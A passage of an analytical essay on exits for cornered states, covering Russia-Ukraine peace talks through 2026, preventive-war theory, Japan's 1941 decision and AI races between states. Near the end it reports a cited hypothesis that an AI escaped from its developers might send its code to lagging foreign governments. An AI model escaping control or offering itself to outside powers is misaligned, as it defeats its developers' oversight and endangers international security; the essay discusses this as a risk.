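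Two days after the decree, Biden told a fundraiser that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since the Cuban missile crisis, and that he doubted anyone could use a tactical nuclear weapon without causing it. According to AP's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel*, officials explained the next day that he did not want anyone to underestimate the danger. The White House said it had seen no sign that Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon.

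The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that the White House at one point privately put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50%. Officials worried particularly about the southern city of Kherson, where up to 30,000 Russian troops had their backs to the Dnipro, a river more than half a kilometre wide. They feared that Putin might use a nuclear weapon to save the troops if Ukraine surrounded them. In late October Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned Western counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", and they suspected that he was inventing a pretext.

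Western governments responded mainly with threats. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, warned Shoigu about the consequences of using a nuclear weapon, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said publicly that they would be catastrophic. In early November, China's leader, Xi Jinping, also spoke out against nuclear use.

### The retreat from Kherson

Ukraine had spent the summer shelling the bridges that supplied the Russian troops in Kherson. On 9 November Russian television showed General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded the invasion, telling Shoigu that he could no longer supply the city. Surovikin recommended withdrawing across the river to save soldiers' lives, and Shoigu gave the order. Putin did not appear in the broadcast. Two days later the troops were gone and Ukrainians were celebrating in the main square.

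Kherson was the only regional capital Russia had captured since February, and Putin had declared it Russian forever less than six weeks before Russia retreated from it. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the region was still part of Russia and that the retreat was not a humiliation. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, and no foreign government had given Putin anything in exchange for leaving.

It also fit a pattern. Russian officials had described the withdrawal from Kyiv as a way to build trust for the talks, the loss of Snake Island in the Black Sea as a "gesture of goodwill", and the flight from Kharkiv as a regrouping. This is very close to what Snyder had predicted.

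Opinion polls support the same conclusion. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that approval of Putin fell from 83% in August to 77% in September, when he called up reservists. It was 79% in both October and November, so the retreat from Kherson had no visible effect. Some Russians are afraid to tell pollsters what they think, but that fear should have been about the same each month. These figures suggest that the call-up reduced Putin's support more than the retreat did.

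But Kherson is a poor test of what a cornered Putin would do, because his troops there could retreat across the Dnipro, and did so by pontoon and ferry. Ukraine advanced cautiously and did not cut them off, whether from choice or for lack of means. American officials had feared what would happen if it did, much as Aristides had warned against trapping Xerxes by destroying his bridge over the Hellespont. The Dnipro crossing was a golden bridge in the literal sense, but it also let the Russian force survive to fight elsewhere, as Mardonius's army had fought on in Greece after Xerxes withdrew.

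The retreat is therefore evidence against the view that Putin needed a diplomatic concession before he could give up land. We can infer little from it about what he would have done if Ukraine had trapped the army.

On the day Surovikin recommended withdrawal, the top American general, Mark Milley, urged both sides to seize any chance of peace over the winter. Few people in Washington or Kyiv agreed, because Ukraine had just won twice and expected to win again.

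### The channel through Matthias Warnig

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* revealed that two private American citizens had opened a back channel, a line of communication outside official diplomacy, between Biden's White House and Putin. One of them was Richard Conn, a lawyer who had worked in Russia since 1992. According to Meduza's *An American lawyer helped open a backchannel* (2026), a Russian businessman rang him in March 2022, afraid that the failure to capture Kyiv was pushing Putin towards nuclear weapons.

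Conn recruited Bob Foresman, an American banker who knew Matthias Warnig, one of the few people with direct access to Putin. Warnig was a former East German secret police officer who had run the Nord Stream gas pipeline projects. Conn also kept in touch with Eric Green, who handled Russia at the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff.

According to the participants, Warnig took Putin a message from the White House in October 2022 that the United States was not seeking to change Russia's government or destroy the country, and that Russia faced "no existential threat". Warnig reported back that Putin was willing to discuss ending the war. The message was the kind of assurance Pauly studies, a promise that Putin would survive if he stopped, and it required no concessions from Ukraine.

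Early in 2023 the group drafted a peace plan, summarised in NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026). Russia would withdraw from most of the territory it had captured since February 2022. Ukraine would recognise Russian control of Crimea and allow a land route to it, and NATO countries would guarantee Ukraine's security. Warnig says Putin went through the plan line by line and accepted its approach to territory, but objected to Ukraine joining NATO.

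Alexander Rodnyansky, a film producer, took the plan to Kyiv. Zelensky and his chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, refused to discuss giving up territory because they expected their army to keep winning. The channel closed in February. Warnig blames Sullivan and says Sullivan told Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov that Washington had not authorised the group and did not need it. Former American officials deny this. They told the *Financial Times* that Ushakov had never raised the subject, and that they had treated Conn as one of many informal sources.

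If Warnig is right, Ukraine could have recovered far more land by signing in early 2023 than it has recovered since. But only Warnig says that Putin agreed. Meduza's *A lawyer, a banker, and Putin's ex-Stasi friend* (2026) reports that Max Seddon, who wrote the story, has made the same point. NEWSru.co.il also notes that the newspaper found no convincing evidence that Russia's leaders were ready for such a deal.

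In *Diplomacy by Amateurs*, Bondarev (2026), a Russian diplomat who resigned over the invasion, gives reasons to doubt the story that Russia planned to withdraw. He asks why Putin would give up four regions only months after declaring them part of Russia. The plan was also odd because Russia would leave the land corridor to Crimea and then need Ukraine's permission to use it again. Bondarev suspects that the story came out just before the American midterm elections to make Ukraine look responsible for the war, though he has no evidence of that.

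He also criticizes the October message for telling Putin what the United States would not do without asking for anything in return. He thinks Putin took the assurance and gave nothing for it. The criticism would be fair if the message had gone alone, but in the same weeks Putin was hearing from Austin and Sullivan what would happen if he used a nuclear weapon, and the message added the assurance that their threats lacked. Conn and Foresman believed that they had helped to prevent a nuclear attack. They may have, but so many governments were sending Putin messages that autumn that no one can isolate the effect of theirs.

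### Stalemate, a mutiny and the entry into Kursk

Ukraine's next offensive began in June 2023, the same week that Charap's article appeared, and advanced only a few miles towards the Sea of Azov. That November Ukraine's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told *The Economist* that the war had reached a stalemate. In a reply to Charap reproduced in *Should Ukraine Negotiate With Russia?* (Natalukha 2023), Dmytro Natalukha, a Ukrainian member of parliament, had attacked the assumption that a decisive outcome was out of reach, but Charap was closer to right on the military question.

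Putin faced the most serious challenge to his rule in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. Prigozhin had spent months telling Russians that their generals were lying about the war, which shows that control of television could not protect Putin from armed men who knew what was happening at the front. Putin called the mutiny treason, then offered Prigozhin an exit to Belarus without charges. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. Western officials suspected the Kremlin, which denied responsibility. If they are right, his death gives others reason to doubt Putin's promises.

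On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region, and within weeks Ukraine claimed nearly 1,300 square kilometres. No foreign army had held Russian territory since the Second World War. Biden had told donors in 2022 that Russia would use whatever force it needed, including nuclear weapons, if the motherland was threatened. Putin called the attack a provocation and put the security service in charge of a "counterterrorist operation". Russia, with help from North Korean soldiers, took until the following spring to drive the Ukrainians out.

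Ukraine's invasion of Kursk showed that entering Russian territory was not enough by itself to make Putin use nuclear weapons. Zelensky's claim that it exposed Russia's red lines as an illusion goes too far. Ukraine had taken some villages and one small town, while Russia was advancing in Donetsk, the region it most wanted, so Putin could wait. In November 2024 he approved a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons, so he evidently still wanted people to worry about them.

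### What Russia asked for in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 promising to end the war quickly, and his envoys offered Putin much of what Biden had refused to discuss. In April, sources told the *Financial Times* that Putin had offered to stop on the current front line and might drop his claim to the land Ukraine still held in the four annexed regions. Meanwhile, American officials suggested they might recognise some of Russia's annexations, according to Meduza's *Putin offers to freeze Ukraine invasion along current battle lines* (2025).

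If he made that offer, it did not last. In May, Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul again, and Russia refused a 30-day ceasefire. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, judged that Russia was using the promise of further talks to put off new American sanctions. In June, Russia published a memorandum demanding that Ukraine recognise the annexations and limit its army.

Putin and Trump then met in Alaska in August. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that each side left believing the other had promised something. The Americans thought that Putin would meet Zelensky. The Russians thought they had agreed to strong Western guarantees for Ukraine, and that in return Ukraine would leave the Donbas, the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Neither happened. Ambiguity had helped the United States and China in 2001 because nobody had to act on it, but here each government expected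 the other to do what it thought had been promised.

In November 2025 the United States presented a 28-point plan under which Ukraine would give up the rest of Donetsk. Fortune (2025) reports that Ukraine faced a Thanksgiving deadline, and that European officials hurried to write a counter-proposal to give Zelensky more time. Putin said the plan could be a basis for a settlement. Ukraine was short of money and troops, and Russian attacks had damaged its power supply. The pressure to accept an exit had shifted from Russia to Ukraine.

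Some Ukrainians reasonably compared this plan to Munich. It was closer to appeasement than to an off-ramp, because Russia would have received towns and fortifications that its army had failed to capture in more than three years. More than 200,000 people were living in that part of Donetsk in the summer of 2025.

The plan led to more talks but no agreement. In August 2026, Putin dismissed all of Ukraine's proposals as "exotic and unacceptable", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026).

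Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still wanted the rest of Donetsk and had come to talk about Europe's security order rather than a ceasefire. The head of the Russian delegation, Vladimir Medinsky, said that "every inch of our land will be returned to Russia". According to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), Russia and Ukraine agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange. Trump's envoy Jared Kushner and the Ukrainian delegation reported progress on security guarantees, but Kushner called territory the hardest question.

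The delegations disagreed about who held parts of the Donbas. Zelensky said the Russians had claimed to control land that Ukraine held, and that the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's account (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*).

On 12 November Putin told the American envoys in Moscow that the only acceptable line was Russia's "state border", by which he meant a border that included all four regions in full. Averre (2026), in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*, compares this with Russia's earlier demands. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the negotiators had returned to the "ideas and approaches" of December 2021, when Russia wanted NATO to stop admitting members and pull its forces back from eastern Europe.

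| Date | Where the terms come from | Territory | Ukraine's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Istanbul draft | Left to the two presidents | Neutrality, a small army, and guarantees that Russia could veto |
| Early 2023 | Private plan that Putin partly accepted, according to Warnig | Russia leaves most land taken since the invasion and keeps Crimea | Protection by NATO countries, with Putin opposing membership |
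| April 2025 | Putin's reported offer to the American envoy | Both sides stop on the front line | Not reported |
| June 2025 | Russian memorandum | Recognition of Russia's annexations | Neutrality, no foreign troops, limits on the army |
| November 2026 | Putin and his negotiators | All of the four regions, including land Ukraine holds | Limits on NATO in eastern Europe as well |

The 2023 and April 2025 rows rest on unconfirmed reports. In the other rows, Russia's terms became harsher each time. A negotiator may open with more than he expects to get, but Putin had been making roughly the same territorial demand for at least 17 months.

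Talks continued into December. After meeting Putin, Witkoff said Europeans would take part in another round (Meduza, *After meeting with Putin, Witkoff says new round of peace talks agreed*, 2026). In Washington, Kushner told senators that the United States and Europe were working on ideas to send to Moscow "very soon". When he said Putin thought NATO was aimed at him, senators of both parties reportedly answered, "It is!" (Vivdych, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*, 2026). Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers* (2026) reported on 4 December that the envoys had met British, German and French officials to continue the work.

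### Whose predictions came true

Applebaum's first prediction has held up best since 2023. American negotiators offered Putin several ways to stop the war, some of them very generous, and he asked for more. Her second prediction, that he would break an agreement, is untested because he has not made one to end this war. But Russia has a poor record of keeping agreements. It promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and seized Crimea 20 years later.

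Snyder was right that Putin could retreat without foreign help, at least from Kyiv and Kherson. But if Putin can declare victory whenever he likes, the simplest explanation for his decision to keep fighting is that he wants the land and a say over Ukraine's future, and still thinks he can get them. He ignored his own annexation when his army had to leave Kherson, then cited it four years later to demand Kherson back. Since he can treat a vow that way, he does not face much of an audience cost for retreating.

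The fear that defeat would lead Putin to use nuclear weapons has not come true. He lost Kherson and, for a time, part of Kursk. Neither loss threatened his hold on power or on Crimea, and his troops could retreat from both places, so he might still react differently to a worse defeat. The warnings of 2022 very likely made some difference too.

Charap was right that neither army could win outright. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including up to 450,000 deaths, and Putin still did not hold all of Donetsk. But the stalemate has not led to the armistice Charap hoped for. He could answer that Washington wasted two years before starting talks, and that the Korean armistice also took two years to negotiate. However, Russia's demands grew after talks began, and a late start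 does not easily explain that.

Ukraine correctly predicted that an exit for Russia would require Ukraine to give up land. Nearly every serious proposal since 2025 has included this condition, and in the November 2025 plan it covered land that Russia had never captured.

The critics of an exit have the better record, mostly because Russia seldom expected to do worse by fighting on, which is when, in theory, an exit can tempt a government. Putin probably did expect that for a few months in 2022, and the best evidence of Russian flexibility comes from that year and the following winter. For most of the war he has believed that time was on his side, and a leader who believes that treats each new offer as a reason to wait for a better one.

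That belief may be getting harder to hold. Averre notes that Ukrainian counterattacks retook ground in 2026 and that Russia's central bank expects growth of less than 1%. In August, CIA Director John Ratcliffe gave the head of Russia's security service a "bleak assessment" of Russia's position, according to a New York Times report cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe. If Putin comes to share that assessment, the argument of October 2022 will start again, and Ukraine will still want to know who would have to make the concessions.

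## When the state, and not only its leader, is desperate

Matthias Warnig says he took a message to Putin in October 2022 that contained two promises. One was not to overthrow Putin, which protects him and the people around him. The other, not to destroy Russia, addresses a fear that officers, officials and ordinary Russians may share, and it would matter just as much under Putin's successor.

An amnesty or safe exile may satisfy a leader who, like those Goemans studied, fears prison after a defeat. It does nothing for an elite and a public who fear that defeat will leave the country weak for decades, cost it territory or bring down the whole regime. One way to tell which fear is driving a government is to ask whether the leader's likely successors would make the same choice. If they would, the exit has to offer something to the state.

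### Why a declining state may fight now

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects a rival to become too strong to resist. The familiar explanation is that the declining state fears being attacked. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds this explanation incomplete. War harms both sides, so a rising state has good reason to offer its rival concessions while it is still weak. But it would have to keep making those concessions after it became strong, when the rival could no longer force it to.

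On this account, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects an attack and doesn't doubt the rival's intentions, because even a well-meaning government tends to use the bargaining power it has. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Fearon thinks a Russian promise to hold back would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War on its own.

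Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. The declining state has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth half of 80, or 40. Its rival's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. The rival could then get 64 by fighting and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the declining state at most 36, so the declining state does better to fight now. A permanent equal split would give each side 50, more than either can expect from fighting now, but the rival would abandon it once it was strong. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 70%, the declining state could still keep 44 and would rather wait.

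Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys. In the example *d* is 0.2, so the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. Because Δ measures the change from one round of bargaining to the next, a slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size.

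A concession can itself cause the decline. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. A state can often make a series of small concessions without a war, since each one barely changes the military odds. Powell shows that bargaining may break down over something like a mountain pass, which changes the odds all at once.

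Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. European powers once did this by letting their rivals gain territory in compensation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a lead in advanced AI, but such a lead, like an industrial one, is harder to hand over than a province.

### Every group that can block the exit

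Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) instead describes a leader playing a two-level game, bargaining with a foreign government and with people at home at the same time. The people at home must ratify any agreement, which for Putnam means consenting to it, with or without a vote. He calls the range of agreements they would accept the win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each failed in one capital or the other.

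Suppose a government occupies some territory and its opponent will let it keep up to half. The prime minister would settle for 20% and the navy for 30%, but the army insists on 70%. If the army can bring down the cabinet, there is no deal, and making the offer easier for the prime minister to accept will not produce one. The off-ramp has to satisfy the army, compensate it in some other way, or help the others overrule it.

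The army may resist even terms that would be good for the country. Powell describes how a state can go to war because domestic factions cannot commit to sharing what they have. An army that ends its war may lose money and influence, and the politicians who promise to protect its position may break that promise once it is weaker.

Sometimes a leader makes a promise in good faith and then cannot get it accepted at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and the other government may struggle to distinguish it from cheating. But foreign pressure can also help a leader at home. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into extra spending that he privately wanted but could not easily have got past his opponents otherwise.

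Japan's armed forces had this kind of veto in 1941. Serving officers headed the army and navy ministries, and either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Civilians had overruled the navy's objections to a disarmament treaty in 1930, and a nationalist shot the prime minister that November. No foreign government could have protected a Japanese leader from that danger.

### Japan's oil

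By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and could not finish the war. In July its troops moved into southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and American and Dutch oil shipments to Japan stopped. Leaders in Tokyo had put the chance of such a break at fifty-fifty or less, according to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese account written from the navy's standpoint.

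On 6 September the leadership met before the emperor. In his *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki* (1941), Teiichi Suzuki said that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. In July Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, had given the emperor a longer estimate, saying that the oil would last about two years in peacetime.

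In his speech *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano* (1941), Nagano argued for haste but admitted that Japan could not force a victory. American forces were growing so fast that Japan would struggle to oppose them by the second half of 1942. Yet Japan had no means of invading the United States or breaking its will to fight. Even if the navy won a great battle, the Americans would probably settle into a long war, which was what Japan least wanted.

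*Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War* collects the navy's figures, which show how quickly it expected to fall behind. The navy put its usable fleet at about 75% of the American one in 1941, and expected 50% at best in 1943 and 30% or less in 1944. It thought the United States would build more than 100,000 aircraft in 1944, against 12,000 for the Japanese navy. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, said the navy had a very good chance in the opening operations but could not be confident of winning if the war went into a third year. He also saw great risk in negotiating, because if talks failed later, Japan would have to fight from a worse position.

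A rough calculation, which assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two fleets combined, suggests how much the oil mattered. Japan's chance falls from 43% in 1941 to 23% in 1944, and under Powell's condition an attack makes sense only if war would destroy less than about 17% of what is at stake. If Japan's fleet runs out of fuel and its chance falls to zero, the limit rises to 30%. Both limits look low for a war that Nagano expected to be long.

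Even this makes the decision look better than it was, because the model fixes the odds of winning on the day a war begins. The navy expected the fleet ratio to go on falling after Japan attacked. Its leaders hoped to make up for that by seizing oilfields and a chain of bases, and then relied on what Nagano called "the development of the world situation". The theory of preventive attack explains why they thought waiting was dangerous, but not why they thought fighting would be better, and they were not at all sure that it would be.

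*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) objects that the models of Fearon and Powell do not predict Japan's attack. The paper classes Japan as weak but rising, and in those models a rising state should keep the peace and go on growing. The embargo partly answers this objection, since a country that cannot buy fuel is no longer rising. But it also means that the United States had caused part of Japan's decline and could have reversed that part by selling oil. The United States was much less likely to stop building ships, which it also needed for a war with Germany.

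### Konoe's summit and the army's veto

Prince Fumimaro Konoe, the prime minister, wanted to settle matters with President Franklin Roosevelt in person. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, a chronology from a Japanese government archive, records that Ambassador Kichisaburo Nomura gave Secretary of State Cordell Hull a copy of Konoe's message on 28 August, Tokyo time. Washington was worried about what Putnam calls involuntary defection, and replied that the two governments would have to agree on the main issues first because some people in Japan would try to obstruct a settlement.

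A summit might instead have worked as Bonn later did for Schmidt, by giving Konoe an agreement he could use against the army. Sir Robert Craigie, the British ambassador in Tokyo, thought the opportunity was real and cabled London on 5 October that it would be foolish to miss it through too much caution.

The terms that Konoe and his colleagues had approved on 6 September left him little to offer. The United States and Britain were to restore trade, stop strengthening their bases in the Far East, stop helping the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, and leave Japan to settle the war in China. In return, Japan would respect the neutrality of the Philippines, leave Indochina after a fair peace, and not use it as a base for attacking any neighbour except China. If diplomacy showed little promise by early October, Japan would decide on war.

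Konoe called four ministers to his house on 12 October. He and the foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it, according to JACAR. The navy minister left the choice to Konoe without saying that his service doubted it could win a long war. The minutes in *Period of Tension* show that the ministers then approved a paper from Tojo under which Japan would keep its troops abroad and everything it had gained in China. Konoe said he could not take responsibility for a war, and his cabinet resigned on 16 October.

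Konoe could leave office without going to prison, and his departure is a partial test of whether the leader or the state was desperate. The emperor told Konoe's successor, Tojo, to review the situation without being bound by the September decision. The new cabinet and the service chiefs spent a week on questions that included what would follow if Japan accepted all the American terms, and whether synthetic oil would let Japan avoid war. They then chose to keep negotiating while preparing to attack, and to fight if they had no agreement by the beginning of December.

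This case is an imperfect test, because Tojo had led the opposition to withdrawal and the service chiefs kept their posts. A cabinet of moderates might have decided differently, if the army had let one govern. But promising Konoe or Tojo safety would not have given Japan oil, and the army would still have wanted to stay in China.

### The interim agreement that Washington dropped

Tokyo prepared two offers. Plan A was a general settlement in which Japanese troops would stay in parts of northern China and on Hainan for a stated period, and the rest would leave after peace with China. If the Americans asked how long, Nomura was to say about 25 years. Roosevelt's answer to him was noncommittal. On 20 November Nomura and a second envoy, Saburo Kurusu, presented Plan B, a stopgap that would undo the latest escalation and leave the other issues for later.

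Hull objected most to its terms on China. Nomura reported that Hull was "terribly aroused" by them, in an intercepted cable reproduced with *President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State*. Even so, Hull's State Department drafted its own modus vivendi, a temporary arrangement that lets two sides live with a dispute they have not settled. The 22 November version is the department's *Draft of Proposed “Modus Vivendi” With Japan*.

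| Issue | Japan's Plan B, 20 November | American draft, 22 November | Hull note, 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina | Troops move from the south to the north, and leave after peace | Troops leave the south, and no more than 25,000 stay in the north | All Japanese forces leave |
| China | The United States stops aiding Chiang | The United States does not object to talks or a truce | All Japanese forces leave, and Japan recognises only Chiang's government |
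| Trade and oil | Normal trade resumes, with oil | Assets unfrozen, but export controls stay | Assets unfrozen, and talks on a trade treaty |
| Duration | Until a wider settlement | Three months, renewable | Permanent |

The two stopgap proposals were fairly close on Indochina. Oil was harder to settle, because the 22 November draft still let Washington refuse to export it on national defence grounds. The final draft, three days later, allowed monthly shipments for civilian use only. By Suzuki's estimate, a three-month truce with no oil shipments would have used up about two-fifths of Japan's remaining supply.

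Hull showed the drafts to British, Chinese, Dutch and Australian representatives, but never to the Japanese. China protested strongly. In a telegram reproduced in *Japanese-American relations*, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked Roosevelt whether Chiang was not having "a very thin diet". American officials had also learned that Japanese troopships were heading south. Historians disagree about which of these did most to get the idea abandoned.

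On 26 November Hull gave Nomura and Kurusu a ten-point outline of a permanent settlement, now known as the Hull note. When Kurusu asked whether this was the reply to Japan's stopgap proposal, Hull said he had to answer this way because there was so much public turmoil in both countries, according to the American *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation* (1941). The note is headed "tentative and without commitment" in "The World and Japan" Database's *Hull Note* (1941). By Nomura's account, Hull added that he was not insisting on an immediate withdrawal. The earlier American draft had explicitly exempted Manchuria, the part of north-eastern China that Japan had seized in 1931. In the final note, Hull demanded withdrawal from "China" without specifying whether that included Manchuria.

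Tokyo took the note as Washington's final position. *Period of Tension* says the note "drove Japan to the final decision", but that account was written from the navy's side, and the conclusion suits the navy. The carriers that would attack Pearl Harbor had sailed before Hull handed over the note, though Tokyo could still have recalled them. JACAR's *Data commentary* records that on 1 December Tojo told another conference before the emperor that war was the only choice left.

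### Would Japan have accepted an exit?

Historians have argued about this since the war. Herbert Feis, in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950), doubted that a summit could have succeeded, because Konoe was bound by terms he had helped to approve. Paul Schroeder, in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941* (1958), thought Washington had been close to getting what it most needed, which was a halt to Japan's southward advance and a looser Japanese alliance with Germany. In his view, it lost this chance by insisting that Japan withdraw from China. Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), faults the Americans for underestimating fear and honour in Japan and expecting too much of sanctions, and the Japanese for underestimating how united an angry American public would be.

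The evidence favours Feis on a permanent settlement. Nomura reported that two of the three disputed questions were virtually solved and that the third, Japanese troops in China, was the one that mattered. No agreement on that question could have won the necessary support in both countries. The Japanese army would not leave, and Nomura warned Tokyo on 13 November that the Americans would rather fight than make another Munich at China's expense. In a Gallup poll that September, 70% of Americans favoured checking Japan even at the risk of war, up from 57% in July. Schroeder could reply that Washington might have left China out of the bargain, but American silence about China would not have satisfied Tokyo, which also required Washington to stop helping Chiang.

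That demand is also the main reason to doubt that Tokyo would have accepted a three-month truce. On 24 November Tokyo told Nomura that oil and an end to American aid for Chiang were both "absolutely indispensable". It had already turned down a simpler arrangement that Nomura had suggested on his own initiative. The army chief, Hajime Sugiyama, had warned that by spring Japan might have to fight the Soviet Union as well, so the army had its own reason to refuse a delay.

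Still, a truce had a better chance than anything else. Both governments had drafted one, and Tokyo had previously softened terms it had called final. Nomura had advised his government to wait a month or two until the course of the world war was clearer. In early December the Soviet army drove the Germans back from Moscow, and Japanese leaders who were counting on a German victory might have reconsidered. Since Hull never presented the American draft, nobody knows whether Tokyo would have dropped its demand about China to get a truce.

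China would have borne much of the burden of any such truce, because oil for Japan would have helped the Japanese army keep fighting there. Chiang therefore had much the same complaint as Ukraine in 2022.

### What an exit for a state has to contain

Japan's leaders wanted security against American forces that were growing every month. The Hull note offered a non-aggression pact, which would not have changed the number of American ships. A limit on American bombers and bases in the Philippines would have come closer to Fearon's remedy, and Japan had asked for something like it. But Washington saw those forces as its best means of deterring an attack, and a limit that reassured Tokyo would also have made the Philippines easier to take.

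Resources were easier to supply because the United States controlled them. It could have sold Japan about as much oil each month as Japan used, enough to keep the Japanese reserve from shrinking but not enough to build it up for an attack. Washington would have kept its leverage, because it could have ended the sales as soon as Japanese troops moved south.

The army also cared about status. It had lost many men in China and did not want to leave on American orders with nothing to show for its losses. An exit would have had to let the army describe withdrawal as the result of a peace with China, and probably let it keep some of its influence at home. Nomura proposed that Roosevelt and the emperor exchange personal messages, which might have let the army obey the emperor rather than Washington. Tokyo rejected the idea on 28 November.

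Japan could have found it easier to withdraw from China over several years, with the government presenting each stage separately. A short truce could also have given both sides a chance to see how the war in Europe was going. But a state that expects to grow weaker will not wait unless something slows its decline. Unless Japan received oil during the truce, each month would have strengthened Nagano's argument for attacking at once.

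## Exits for states that fear losing an AI race

In 1941 the Japanese navy could count the ships and aircraft that would soon outnumber its own. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect governments to feel a similar fear of falling behind in AI, where a rival's lead is much harder to measure. They think AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A government that saw a rival nearing such a lead might take grave risks to prevent it.

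Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin their argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* by imagining an AI that does AI research as well as the best humans, works 100 times as fast and runs in 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace. The leader might then design weapons that nobody else could match. With what they call "subnuclear dominance", the leader could wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, but the rival could still answer with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down its missiles.

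James Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state may attack, doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report his argument that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Fearon's essay appeared in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that debates whether such AI would change the nuclear balance at all. Rendall and colleagues also cite others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But governments act on what they believe, so leaders who expect a permanent defeat are cornered even if the technology could never cause one.

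### What a lagging state might gamble on

A government that is behind can save time by skipping safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival, a choice they summarise as "risk omnicide or lose". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If two states each ran an independent 10% risk of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%.

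*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they fear losing more than a catastrophe. In a third case, the frontrunner is willing to pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A leader that slows down for safety can therefore tempt the state behind it to race. The laggard becomes most desperate when both sides are confident that superintelligence is possible, whereas moderate uncertainty makes pausing more attractive.

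Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model gives conditions under which a pause would serve both states, but it cannot show that those conditions hold. The paper also says the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

A weaker state might also let AI control its weapons before anyone can show that the system is reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite the "dead hand", a Soviet system for launching a nuclear reply even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and suggest that automated launch might appeal to states that are falling behind. Like burning one's own bridge, it commits the state in advance, which gives a rival less reason to strike first. But an AI may misread a crisis, and an enemy may manipulate it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should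 keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule.

A state that fears losing the race might also gamble on help from an AI that has escaped its developers. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that such a system might send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". Nobody knows whether an AI would try this. If one did, a government that expected to lose everything would be more likely to accept than one with a tolerable future, so giving lagging states an exit would make them less likely to accept.

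### Would anyone bomb a data centre?

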